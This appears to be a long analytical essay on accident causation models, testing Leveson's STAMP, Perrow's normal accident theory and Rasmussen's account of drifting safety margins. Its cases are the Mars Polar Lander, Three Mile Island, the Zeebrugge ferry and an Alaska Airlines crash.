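The touchdown program on the Mars Polar Lander was a controller whose main job was to shut off the engines at the right moment. Leveson traces the loss to the program's process model, which registered a landing while the craft was still in the air. The software chapter of JPL's official investigation, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, explains how this could happen.

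The program read the sensor in each leg every 10 milliseconds. If two readings in a row showed touchdown, it set a flag for that leg. In tests, the jolt of the legs unfolding produced false signals that typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds. A signal had to last at least 10 milliseconds to set the flag, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to set it. The flag then stayed set, because no line of the program cleared it.

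About a minute after the legs unfolded, the radar would detect that the craft was 40 metres up. The program would then reject as broken any sensor that showed a touchdown at that moment. By then the jolt was over and the sensor was reading correctly, so it would pass the check. With a flag set and a sensor that seemed healthy, the program would have shut off the engines, even though the radar reading that allowed it to do so showed that the craft had not landed. Engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, corrected the fault with one extra line that clears the flag before each new check.

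The engineers had the program start reading the sensors well before the craft entered the atmosphere, which was earlier than necessary. Sudden changes in the processor's workload had caused trouble on other missions, and the engineers wanted to keep the workload steady. The early readings exposed the program to the false signal. JPL concludes that, in hindsight, it would have been better not to read the sensors above 40 metres.

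The people who built the lander were also controllers, and their feedback failed several times. A test on 16 June 1997 gave signs of the false signal. Two weeks later, reviewers went through the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the signal. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but an error in a drawing had led to the sensors being wired incorrectly, and no signal appeared. Technicians corrected the wiring and confirmed that pushing on the footpads produced a signal, but the team never unfolded the legs again. The software also passed a test with a sensor stuck on, which gave the team some confidence in the design.

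The same pattern appears at higher levels. JPL had to deliver the lander for about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, an earlier low-cost mission. It therefore relied heavily on its contractor, Lockheed Martin, and its own line managers could see almost nothing of the project.

After the loss, engineers discovered the flaw by chance while testing the 2001 lander. Someone pressed the touchdown-simulation button too early, released it on realising the mistake, and was surprised when the engines later shut off too soon.

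Based on tests of the legs, JPL thinks at least one of them almost certainly gave a false signal that the software accepted. Its conclusion that the engines then shut off early depends on the lander still working when the powered descent began. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, the board judged six other failures plausible, including a micrometeoroid puncturing the heat shield and the parachute coming down on top of the lander. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team also named early shutdown as the most probable cause, but it cites JPL's report for the analysis, so it adds little independent support.

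This uncertainty does little to weaken Leveson's argument. Even if a micrometeoroid destroyed the lander first, tests of its legs and a reading of its code show that working sensors and software that met its written specification would together have destroyed it.

### Objections

One objection is that "inadequate control" fits every accident. Leveson counts component failures, outside disturbances and unsafe interactions as causes of accidents whenever they are not adequately controlled. If a micrometeoroid had pierced the heat shield, an analyst could call that inadequate control of an outside disturbance. If the parachute had smothered the lander, that would be inadequate control of where the parachute came down. STAMP fits all seven of the board's plausible failures, so its fit with the most likely one is not evidence for it.

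Event chains have the same weakness, since one can describe any accident as a chain of events. It is fairer to judge both models by what they lead people to look for and whether people find it in time. Leveson writes that her methods have proved more effective, cheaper and easier to use than the older ones, but she is reporting her own team's experience. Trials comparing STPA, the hazard analysis based on STAMP, with older methods would be better evidence.

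The Polar Lander case offers some support for the older methods, including the fault tree, which starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The specialists' fault tree included the premature touchdown signal, and after the loss, engineers used another to find a second software error. The lander was supposed to switch to a spare radio receiver if it received nothing from Earth for a set time. But after landing, the program skipped the countdown unless the lander had already received a command on the surface. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, no command could have arrived, so this program would never have switched to the spare. A separate backup sequence could have made the switch a few days later in some cases. JPL advised future projects to consider drawing up fault trees before planning their tests.

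This is a fault in the logic of a design. Leveson calls fault trees inadequate if they focus on component failure, which is a narrower criticism than saying that failure-based methods miss such faults. A team that also includes misleading signals and missing commands in its fault tree already follows much of her advice.

STAMP does not solve the stopping problem either. Analysts no longer have to pick a first event, but they still have to decide how far up the hierarchy to go. For the Polar Lander, they could stop at the program, the contractor, JPL, or the officials who set the budget. Leveson would include all of them and does not want investigators to rank causes by importance. But an organisation with limited money has to set priorities, and she cites a proposal to rank remedies instead, by how much they will reduce future losses. This is sensible, but the reduction is hard to estimate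 without the kind of probabilities that Leveson distrusts.

STAMP still includes component failures as one way a constraint can go unenforced. This framing adds little to the explanation of a corroded tank, and Leveson grants that event-chain models work best for accidents caused by component failures. Many accidents involve both component failures and unsafe interactions. On the Polar Lander, a wiring mistake spoiled the test that might have revealed the unsafe interaction.

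Aviation's safety record also supports Leveson's case less than she suggests. In *Safety-III*, she credits a systems approach with spectacular reductions in aircraft accidents and notes that many of the best improvements concerned the organisations around the aircraft. But she also says that standard safety engineering has explained accidents as chains of failures with a root cause for at least a century, and that methods based on systems theory have only recently begun to prevail. Flying therefore became much safer while most engineers were still using the model she wants to replace. They may have succeeded because they looked at the whole air transport system anyway, but if so, they didn't need STAMP to do it.

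### Safety-III and Safety-II

*Safety-III* also criticizes the ideas of the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel. He contrasts Safety-I, which aims for as few things as possible to go wrong, with Safety-II, which aims for as many things as possible to go right by studying everyday success. Leveson replies that no industry has ever relied on Safety-I as he describes it, and that "right" and "wrong" are too vague to be useful, since something can go both right and wrong at the same time, as her polluting chemical plant does.

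Part of their dispute is about whether a component's past success is evidence that the whole system is safe. Leveson describes a real case in which a patient went into surgery without a drug that the operation required. The nurse had never given this drug before similar operations, and no harm had resulted. But this kind of surgery was new to the hospital, and nobody had told her that it required the drug. The doctor and nurse did not discuss the drug in their usual conversation beforehand, because they had never needed to. The electronic record did not show who was responsible for giving it, and everyone thought somebody else was doing so. The drug was missed three times before anyone investigated the case with Leveson's methods.

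Counting the nurse's successes would have been misleading, because they all came from operations in which the drug did not matter. An engineer who relies on a component's good record in earlier products runs the same risk. Leveson's point is that evidence about a part applies only to the conditions it came from. She writes that systems theory should add to the study of individual parts rather than replace it.

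Hollnagel has a reasonable answer to part of this. In a passage Leveson quotes, he advises investigators to begin with an account of normal, successful work, then look for ways that ordinary variations, "alone or in combination", could lead to a loss of control. This is close to her own idea of a component interaction accident. She objects that investigators already know how things usually go right. But the staff at this hospital did not know, since each wrongly assumed that a colleague was giving the drug. An investigator who asked only what went wrong that day would have concluded that a nurse forgot a drug, and missed that she normally left it out.

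## Three Mile Island: operators acting on a misleading signal

On 28 March 1979, trained operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania turned down a working safety system because they believed the reactor had too much water. It actually had too little, and part of the core melted. In Leveson's terms, the operators' process model of the plant was wrong.

Pumps circulated water in a closed loop through the reactor, which heated it, and high pressure kept it from boiling. In the steam generators, this water heated a separate supply, the feedwater, which turned to steam and drove a turbine. A tank connected to the loop, called the pressurizer, held water with a cushion of steam above it. No gauge showed the water level in the core, so operators judged how much water was in the loop by the level in the pressurizer. A relief valve on top of this tank could let out steam if the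 pressure rose too high. If that valve stuck open, the operators could close a second one, the block valve. If the loop lost water, emergency pumps would inject more.

### The first three hours

Just after four in the morning the feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. The water in the loop could no longer get rid of its heat, so it expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Radioactive decay kept producing heat at about 6 per cent of the earlier rate, so the core still needed cooling.

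The relief valve should have closed five seconds later, but it stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes. During the first 100 minutes, the system lost some 32,000 gallons of water, more than a third of its capacity.

The control panel had an indicator light for this valve. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) found that the light showed only that a signal had been sent to close the valve. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. The plant had installed this light, rather than one that sensed the valve's position, after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. As far as anyone knows, the light worked as designed. Its design had the same defect as the sensor specification in the braking example, which covered when a report was sent but not when it arrived.

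Within a minute the water level in the pressurizer began to rise. About two minutes into the accident the pressure dropped sharply, and the emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The level kept rising. Instructors had taught the operators never to let the pressurizer fill completely, or "go solid", because without its cushion of steam the pressure is hard to control and equipment may be damaged. Two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control room operators, shut down one pump and cut back the other, leaving a flow of less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the rapid rise had made him think the pumps were adding too much water.

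At first the water level in the pressurizer rose because pumps were adding water faster than it escaped, and because the water was heating up and expanding. About five and a half minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the water in the reactor to boil. Steam bubbles formed and pushed water into the pressurizer. From then on, a rising level was a sign that the core was losing its water. The operators saw the high level and began to drain water from the loop.

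According to the Kemeny Commission, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not reduced the injection of cooling water, even with the relief valve stuck open.

Other readings pointed to a leak. The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F (141°C), and one of the plant's procedures required operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). But the pipe had been hotter than that for weeks because of a small leak, and the crew had got used to it. Jens Rasmussen called this kind of drift towards the limit of safe operation "migration". The shift supervisor attributed the high temperature to heat left over from when the valve had opened. At 4:11 an alarm signalled water collecting at the bottom of the containment building. Shortly after five, the main pumps began to shake violently because they were pumping steam as well as water. The operators followed their training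 and turned the pumps off to prevent damage, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded the alarms fell more than an hour behind. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," the other operator, Craig Faust, told the investigators. He had also found that valves on both emergency feedwater lines were shut, and a maintenance tag was covering one of the lights that showed this. He opened the valves eight minutes into the accident. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem to work out. The panel displayed the pressure and temperature of the water, but did not indicate that this combination meant the water was boiling.

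The block valve was finally closed at 6:22, though witnesses disagreed about whose idea it was. The operators did not turn the injection pumps fully on again for almost another hour, and then ran them for only 18 minutes. By that time, as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

The accident caused no injuries or deaths, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade body. The Kemeny Commission estimated that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine were released, while about 7.5 million curies stayed in the cooling loop. The outer barriers mostly worked, so the accident is evidence for defence in depth as well as against it.

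### The same mistake eighteen months earlier

On 24 September 1977, much the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The relief valve stuck open, the level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut the emergency injection. But the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and after about 20 minutes the crew worked out what was wrong and closed the block valve. The plant suffered no serious harm.

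Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that five licensed operators were involved and none objected to cutting the injection. Babcock & Wilcox had taught them to do it, and failed trainees who did not. The rule worked for a leak in a water-filled part of the system, because the pressure and the pressurizer level then fall together and a high level means there is plenty of water. But if steam escapes from the top of the pressurizer, the pressure falls and the level rises. By Derivan's account, neither Babcock & Wilcox nor its competitor Westinghouse had understood this. The rule therefore depended on an assumption about where the leak was, which nobody had written down because they didn't know they were making it.

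If Derivan is right, the operators at Three Mile Island were reliable in the engineer's sense, because they did what their instructions required. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, use them as an example of people who caused an accident by following their training. Their handling of the injection fits that description, but they also did not carry out a written procedure that called for closing the block valve.

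Several people saw the danger in time. After Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memo suggesting new guidance for operators. A colleague answered nine days later that the crew had responded correctly, given how the company trained them. He assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, although they had moved in opposite directions at Davis-Besse. A senior engineer then took up the matter and warned in a memo, 13 months before Three Mile Island, that the same event at full power might well uncover the core and damage the fuel.

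In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, the sociologist Charles Perrow (1981) describes how the company handled the warning. It went to the customer service department, because filling the pressurizer would interrupt a customer's service, and the engineers waited months for an answer. One of them eventually met the responsible manager at the water cooler and asked about it. The manager said something to the effect that there was no problem and hurried off to a meeting. The engineer could not tell whether the manager meant that the pressurizer would not fill up or that the core would stay covered, and he did not pursue the question.

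An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company considering buying a similar reactor, worked out the problem on his own. His report reached Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and never told the plants already running its reactors. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this mistake, but the NRC did not tell the plants either. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants in the years before the accident, and the manufacturer had not informed its customers.

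The Kemeny Commission called this a lack of "closure". People often raised important safety issues and sometimes studied them in some depth, but nobody resolved them or made sure that the lessons reached those who needed them. The official rules also left a gap by requiring quality checks only on equipment classed as "safety-related". That class included neither the relief valve at Three Mile Island nor the pump controllers at Browns Ferry.

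Derivan thinks the investigators let the operators take the blame. He complains that they never said outright that the industry had misunderstood this kind of leak. He suspects they kept quiet because a lawsuit was coming between the plant's owner and the manufacturer, but he infers this only from the omission. The investigators' report is less hard on the operators than he suggests. It calls their actions the main factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but adds that the regulator, the utility and its suppliers shared the lack of understanding behind those actions.

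### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

Perrow, who had written a paper for the Kemeny Commission, thought better communication would not have solved the problem. He called Three Mile Island a "normal accident", meaning that certain systems are bound to have such accidents, though not necessarily often.

His theory rests on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Dulac and colleagues define interactive complexity as the potential for unplanned and unexpected interactions between components that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one soon affects the rest. Complexity makes it hard to work out what is happening, and tight coupling leaves little time to do so. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators boiled dry in less than two minutes.

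Perrow argues that in such a system small faults combine in ways nobody has foreseen. Equipment, designs and operators are never perfect, so there will always be faults to combine. Engineers can train operators for the accidents they have anticipated, but the number of possible combinations is nearly limitless. When an unfamiliar one occurs, the operators interpret it as something they know. One supervisor testified that each decision they made "was based on something we knew about". Perrow thinks adding safety equipment does not solve this problem, because it makes the system more complex.

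Perrow also believes the Babcock & Wilcox manager's account of the ignored memos. The manager denied any failure of communication and said the memo had been a low priority, behind work required by new safety standards. American utilities were sending the NRC about 2,000 reports a year of events that might affect safety, and most of what goes wrong in a plant does no harm. Investigators can pick out the one report that mattered because they know what happened next. Operators would be overwhelmed if every plant, laboratory and manufacturer passed on every warning, but if each organisation filters what it passes on, some important warnings will not get through.

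The right instruction was not obvious either. Experts at Babcock & Wilcox had delayed the memo because they feared that leaving the injection on would fill the pressurizer, which was a real danger. After the accident, the company told operators to leave the injection on. Perrow reports that this proved dangerous when another plant did so a few months later, and that the company moved back towards the old instructions.

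### Was it preventable?

The safety researcher Andrew Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, argues that even this accident does not fit Perrow's theory. He says that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain it, as they do many other disasters. Perrow's theory seems to apply to relatively few accidents, so losing Three Mile Island, its standard example, would seriously weaken the theory. Hopkins also thinks Perrow wanted to shift the blame away from front-line operators, and points out that explaining the accident by management failures does this equally well.

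Hopkins's argument about this accident is stronger than Perrow's. Perrow says normal accidents cannot be anticipated and their warnings make sense only in retrospect. But in the memo, the senior engineer described the faulty valve, the operators' mistake and the probable damage to the core, and recommended a remedy. The engineer was also writing about a real event rather than one of countless imagined combinations of failures. Perrow's point about priorities explains why a reasonable manager might have put the memo aside, but a company can require that warnings about damage to a reactor core be answered by a certain date.

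This does not refute the general theory. Each accident might be preventable even though no organisation manages to prevent them all, because an organisation that deals promptly with this memo may overlook the next. The Kemeny Commission was convinced that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable", but it meant inevitable given poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room, all of which people could improve. Perrow thinks some accidents would still happen even after people had improved everything.

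Leveson disagrees with Perrow on different grounds. She accepts that accidents can emerge from interactions, but in an unpublished paper she argues that engineers know the design of the systems they build, and that "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior". The engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority did so on paper more than a year before the accident. But Babcock & Wilcox knew the design better than he did, and its trainers got the behaviour wrong even after it had occurred at Davis-Besse. Someone can predict a behaviour while the people who write the operating instructions know nothing about it.

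Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with Perrow that more complex systems are likely to have more accidents, other things being equal. They object to how he applies this to whole industries. He classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident and airliners had a very low accident rate. He puts manufacturing and mining among the less risky systems, although oil refineries, chemical plants and mines have bad safety records. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' complexity and coupling from their accident rates, which would make the theory circular.

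These accident rates are evidence against his classification, but weaker evidence against the claim that accidents are inevitable, because an industry can go sixty years without a catastrophe and still have one later. Leveson and her colleagues acknowledge that historians' accounts of near-misses with nuclear weapons could be evidence of either good luck or good defences.

A stronger objection is that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Perrow's article gives an example from Three Mile Island. Babcock & Wilcox had designed its reactors to keep running when the turbine stopped, which saved the utilities money but relied heavily on the relief valve. After the accident, the company had the reactor shut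 down whenever the turbine did, so the valve would have to open less often. This made the plant less tightly coupled without adding another safety device.

Dulac and colleagues add that engineers can protect people from accidents whose causes they have not foreseen. A shipbuilder provides lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink. At Three Mile Island, a gauge showing how much water covered the core would have warned the operators of a leak anywhere in the loop. But according to Perrow, an official at Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to encourage such a gauge because it would increase other problems. He may have been wrong, but any such protection is a new component, and someone has to examine how it interacts with the rest of the system.

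### A failed component and an earlier forecast

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than the Polar Lander that a system can be unsafe when all its parts work, because here a relief valve failed to close. If it had closed, there would have been no accident. The valve's record was also poor enough that a reliability engineer examining the valve alone would have had good reason to replace it.

The failed valve alone was not enough to damage the core. The damage also required an indicator that showed the command sent to the valve rather than the valve's position, a training rule that was wrong for this kind of leak, and operators who trusted both. Better valves would have made the accident less likely but would not have corrected these other problems, and operators would have misread the next leak from the top of a pressurizer in the same way.

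The accident is also hard to use as evidence against component-based analysis because such an analysis had more or less forecast it. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT (not Jens Rasmussen), to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how he drew up fault trees, estimated the probability of each chain of component failures from operating data, and added up the probabilities. The results were published in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, known as WASH-1400.

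At the time, regulators and designers concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. WASH-1400 found that small leaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences. It also analysed human errors, including those that later occurred at Three Mile Island. By 1979, American power reactors had operated for a combined total of more than 400 years. The Kemeny Commission concluded that, on WASH-1400's figures, "such an accident should have been expected during that period". A Los Alamos laboratory report, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, also found the accident consistent with the study's probability estimate.

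A single accident is a weak test of an estimated accident rate. One accident in 400 reactor-years is compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000. Earlier estimates also give little reason for confidence. Wellock describes two from the 1960s. One put the rate of major accidents at no more than one in 500 years of operation, and the other was so low that a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one. WASH-1400 used a much better method, but a review panel set up by the NRC still called some of its calculations "indefensible". According to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history of WASH-1400, the agency disavowed the report's executive summary and told its staff to be cautious with the technique two months before Three Mile Island.

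WASH-1400 deserves more credit for identifying which accidents to worry about. It used an approach that Leveson considers inadequate for complex systems, analysing chains of component failures, but it also had to consider what operators might do. This favours the middle form of the thesis, that evidence about components can be enough if engineers also cover the interactions. The study is also another example of a warning that was not followed through. The NRC had it for years but made no systematic use of it when reviewing reactor designs, and operators went on training for other accidents.

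## Rasmussen's account of how safety margins erode

The crew at Three Mile Island had got used to a hot drain pipe, and the operators at Bhopal to a tank some 15 degrees too warm. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) offers a general explanation for such habits. He argues that competent people doing their ordinary jobs under pressure to save money and effort tend to move a system towards an accident. If so, even a correct check of every component when a plant opens may no longer hold ten years later.

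Rasmussen developed his account after several decades of research at Risø, a Danish national laboratory. His group began by designing control and safety systems for hazardous plants. When they compared their results with accident records, they found that they also had to study the operators, then the people who planned the operators' work, and eventually managers and regulators. They often found that improving the safety of one part of a system led people to adapt in ways nobody had predicted, which cancelled the benefit.

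### Three boundaries and two pressures

Every job leaves people some freedom in how they do it. The people who write instructions cannot foresee all the local circumstances, and they usually write for one task at a time, while workers have several to do. Rasmussen concludes that in practice people never follow rules to the letter. Civil servants can even go on strike by following their rules exactly.

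In Rasmussen's model, three boundaries limit people's freedom in how they work. If the work crosses the first, it costs so much that the company fails. If it crosses the second, it demands more effort than the staff will accept. The third is the limit of safe performance, and people who cross it may lose control of whatever they are working with. *Going Solid*, a paper that applies the model to patient safety, calls the position of the work between these boundaries the operating point. It calls the model descriptive rather than normative, so the model concerns where work tends to go, not where it should be.

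The operating point keeps moving because people constantly adjust to problems such as a late delivery, an absent colleague or a broken tool. Rasmussen compares these adjustments to the random movement of molecules in a gas. By themselves, they would not move the work in any particular direction. But managers push it away from economic failure, and workers who discover an easier method push it away from excessive effort. Both pressures tend to make the work migrate towards the third boundary.

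A technician with an hour for an inspection might find that it takes 50 minutes without one item that has never been faulty. A manager notices the saving and schedules 50 minutes from then on. The next technician starts from the shorter inspection and looks for further savings, perhaps without knowing that the list once had another item.

The diagram of the model also shows a perceived boundary, some way short of the real one. Safety campaigns help to keep people behind it, and the gap between the two boundaries is the margin for error. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post about the model on the blog Surfing Complexity, observes that the diagram seems to represent the state of a system as a point in a space. That suggests one could measure how far the point is from the edge. But the diagram has no units, and the model gives the direction of movement but not its speed, so a manager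 cannot tell from the model alone whether the limit is a week or thirty years away.

### Why safeguards decay unnoticed

A driver who takes a bend too fast may slow down on feeling the tyres begin to slip. Defence in depth can deprive people of that sort of warning. Suppose a chemical tank has a level gauge, a high-level alarm and a basin to catch any overflow. If the operators stop testing the alarm, nothing goes wrong, because they still watch the gauge. Nothing goes wrong either if another department uses the basin to store drums. Each group saves some time or money and concludes from experience that the saving was harmless.

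Whether it really was harmless depends on the other group, because an untested alarm matters much less while the basin is empty. Rasmussen argues that the safe limit for one person depends on which safeguards other people have already given up, and those people may work in another building or for another company. He expects safeguards to degrade steadily wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

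One day the gauge sticks and the tank overflows. Some writers call the earlier build-up of weaknesses accretion, while Rasmussen calls it migration. He notes that investigators often conclude that an accident was "waiting for its release". He thinks that if the staff had prevented the event that triggered it, something else would very likely have triggered it later. On this view, replacing the gauge would postpone the overflow, while testing the alarm and emptying the basin would do more to prevent it.

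Rasmussen's account is also an objection to estimating risk by assuming that protective systems fail independently. Designers of nuclear plants install several such systems, so that only an extremely unlikely coincidence should defeat them all. If the same shortage of money weakens them all over the same few years, their failing together is no longer a coincidence. Rasmussen claims that court reports show this pattern at Bhopal, in the chemical plant explosion at Flixborough in England, in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and at Chernobyl.

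### The Zeebrugge ferry

On 6 March 1987 the British ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open. The crewman who was supposed to close them was asleep in his cabin. Water flooded the car deck and the ship capsized just outside the harbour. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation had confirmed 188 of those deaths by September 1987.

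Rasmussen drew the decisions that led to the accident as a tree with two main branches, rather than stopping at the sleeping crewman as the root cause.

The first branch concerns the ship's stability. It includes the designers' stability analysis and equipment the shipyard had added, which made the vessel heavier. Truck companies routinely put excess loads on board, and passenger managers accepted too many passengers.

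The second branch concerns how the ship docked and sailed. Managers had transferred the Herald to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, so the crew had to change their docking procedure. At high tide, the ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew filled tanks near the bow to lower the deck to the ramp. The ship was still low at the bow when it sailed. Rasmussen adds that the company's standing orders, pressure to save time, the captain's planning and the crew's working patterns together encouraged unsafe rules of thumb.

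All these people were trying to run their own part of the business economically, and most of their decisions look fairly harmless on their own but became dangerous in combination. A ship that floats high at the bow has some chance of surviving a departure with its doors open, at least at low speed in calm water. Each change that lowered the bow or reduced stability made leaving the doors open more dangerous, but the people responsible for the doors had no reason to think their job had changed.

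Mr Justice Sheen, who led the formal investigation, heard that ships of the same company had gone to sea with bow or stern doors open on at least five earlier occasions. Those ships survived, as Rasmussen would expect when people breach one safeguard while others still hold. The earlier sailings also support his claim that a different event could have triggered the accident, since another crewman oversleeping on a later voyage might have caused it.

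But the same evidence counts against part of his explanation. He stresses that the separate decision-makers could not see the whole picture. At this company, some managers knew about earlier open-door sailings, and captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. The company turned them down, although no one needed to see the whole picture to understand why the light would be useful.

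### Migration in a simulation

The conference paper *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns the diagram into a system dynamics model, a set of equations for quantities that build up or drain away over time and affect one another. In the model, pressure for better performance shifts the boundary of what the organisation treats as acceptable. The physical limit stays where it is, so the risk of a catastrophic failure rises as the boundary drifts. In a variety of scenarios, the simulated organisations behaved as Rasmussen had described and ended up "flirting with the margin", where the risk was very high. The modellers also used the simulations to look for ways to make such a system safer.

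Even in a much cruder model, the outcome depends strongly on feedback. Suppose the work starts 50 units from the safety limit, and cost-cutting moves it one unit closer each month. On the worst day of each month, ordinary variation brings it 5 units closer than usual. After 46 months, the usual margin is only 4 units, so the work crosses the limit on the worst day.

Now suppose the staff notice whenever the work comes within 10 units of the limit, and then restore 12 units of margin. They first notice after 36 months, when the usual margin is 14 units and the worst day leaves only 9. They raise the usual margin to 26, it falls to 14 again a year later, and the cycle repeats with no accident. The pressure to cut costs is the same in both cases, but in the second the staff can see their close calls. A safeguard that absorbed those close calls without the staff noticing would make the second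 case the same as the first.

A simulation like this shows that the assumed pressures are enough to produce the result, but not that they did so at a particular company. The modellers built in the forces Rasmussen had described and, unsurprisingly, got the behaviour he had described. Finding out whether a real ferry company was more like the first case or the second would require measuring how fast its safety margin was shrinking and how often its staff noticed.

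### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All four of Rasmussen's main examples are disasters, so they are poor evidence that migration causes disasters. Suppose nine in ten shipping companies cut corners to save money, and this had no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find that the company had cut corners in nine out of ten accidents. To learn whether cutting corners causes accidents, they would also have to examine companies that had not had accidents.

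Many organisations face the same commercial pressure for decades and never have a disaster. A defender of the theory could reply that their accidents have yet to be triggered, but then no evidence could count against the theory. A better reply is that cost pressure is not dominant in those organisations, though this works only if the defender can tell which pressure is dominant without first checking whether the safeguards have decayed. Perrow's theory of normal accidents had a similar problem when he inferred a system's complexity from its accident rate.

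Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Rasmussen notes on his Zeebrugge diagram that an accident analyst can easily identify the combinations that lead to a capsize, while the people making daily decisions very likely cannot. Once a ship has sunk, an investigator can pick out a dozen decisions that led toward the sinking and ignore the hundreds that had no effect or made the ship safer. The company's practice will then look like steady drift even if it had wandered back and forth.

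The safety researcher Sidney Dekker draws a more radical conclusion in *Why we need new accident models*. He argues that in very safe industries, such as Western commercial aviation, accidents follow from normal work rather than from reportable incidents. People don't report what they do every day, so even an honest reporting system would miss the drift. That is a good reason not to rely on incident reports alone, but it goes too far as a general rule, because the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the earlier open-door sailings were clearly incidents.

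### Evidence from before accidents

Dekker's main example avoids part of the hindsight problem because much of the evidence is maintenance schedules written years before the accident. In 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism in its tail broke. The mechanism moved the horizontal part of the tail up and down by turning a long screw inside a nut. Without enough grease, the screw gradually ground away the nut's thread, so mechanics had to lubricate the assembly regularly and, less often, measure how loose it had become. Dekker traces how the intervals between lubrications and between measurements grew.

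| | Flight hours between lubrications | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the lubrication interval by more than about 60 per cent, yet by 1996 the interval was more than seven times its original length. The changes went through committees of regulators, manufacturers and airlines, and some were side effects of rescheduling whole groups of tasks. According to Dekker, nobody broke a rule. Each extension saved time and money that the airline could measure at once. Any loss of safety was invisible as long as the aircraft kept landing, and every safe landing seemed to confirm that the last extension had been harmless.

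The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the last scheduled lubrication, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any. Even if a single botched job caused the accident, the longer lubrication interval had made such a lapse more dangerous, much as Rasmussen's account of drift would suggest. At the original interval, one missed lubrication would have left the part without fresh grease for 600 or 700 hours. By 1996, the same mistake would have left it without fresh grease for about 5,100 hours.

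The evidence still comes from one airline, and people studied its records because it had a crash. A proper test would compare its intervals and wear readings with those of airlines that flew the same aircraft without a crash.

Rasmussen also cites evidence from places where no accident had occurred. In field studies, nuclear plant operators repeatedly modified their instructions during normal work, usually for sensible reasons given their workload. Field studies and reports that American nuclear plants filed with their regulator also revealed what he calls latent errors, which are faults left behind by poor testing, calibration or maintenance. These findings confirm that people adapt their procedures and that safeguards can be weak without anyone noticing, but they do not establish that the weaknesses accumulate or that the adaptations mostly increase danger.

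The evidence about drivers bears more directly on the direction of change. In studies that Rasmussen cites, people compensated for anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths, which cancelled some of the safety these were meant to add. He infers that drivers stay close to the point where they would lose control, guided by how the car feels rather than by any estimate of risk. But a driver gets feedback within seconds, whereas an airline may wait fifteen years to learn the effect of a longer maintenance interval, so it is doubtful how much the driving studies apply to airlines.

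Research on high-reliability organisations suggests that overlapping safeguards can survive under pressure. A group from Berkeley joined long missions on aircraft carriers, where crews launch and recover aircraft under great pressure with few accidents. When the work became intense, the crews switched from their formal ranks to an organisation with overlapping roles, so that one person could catch another's mistake. They had another arrangement for emergencies. Rasmussen reports that the researchers attributed this reliability to constant learning, which was helped by the navy's rapid staff turnover. However, a navy does not have to compete on price. The researchers had also chosen organisations that were already successful, so their evidence has the opposite selection bias to evidence drawn from accidents.

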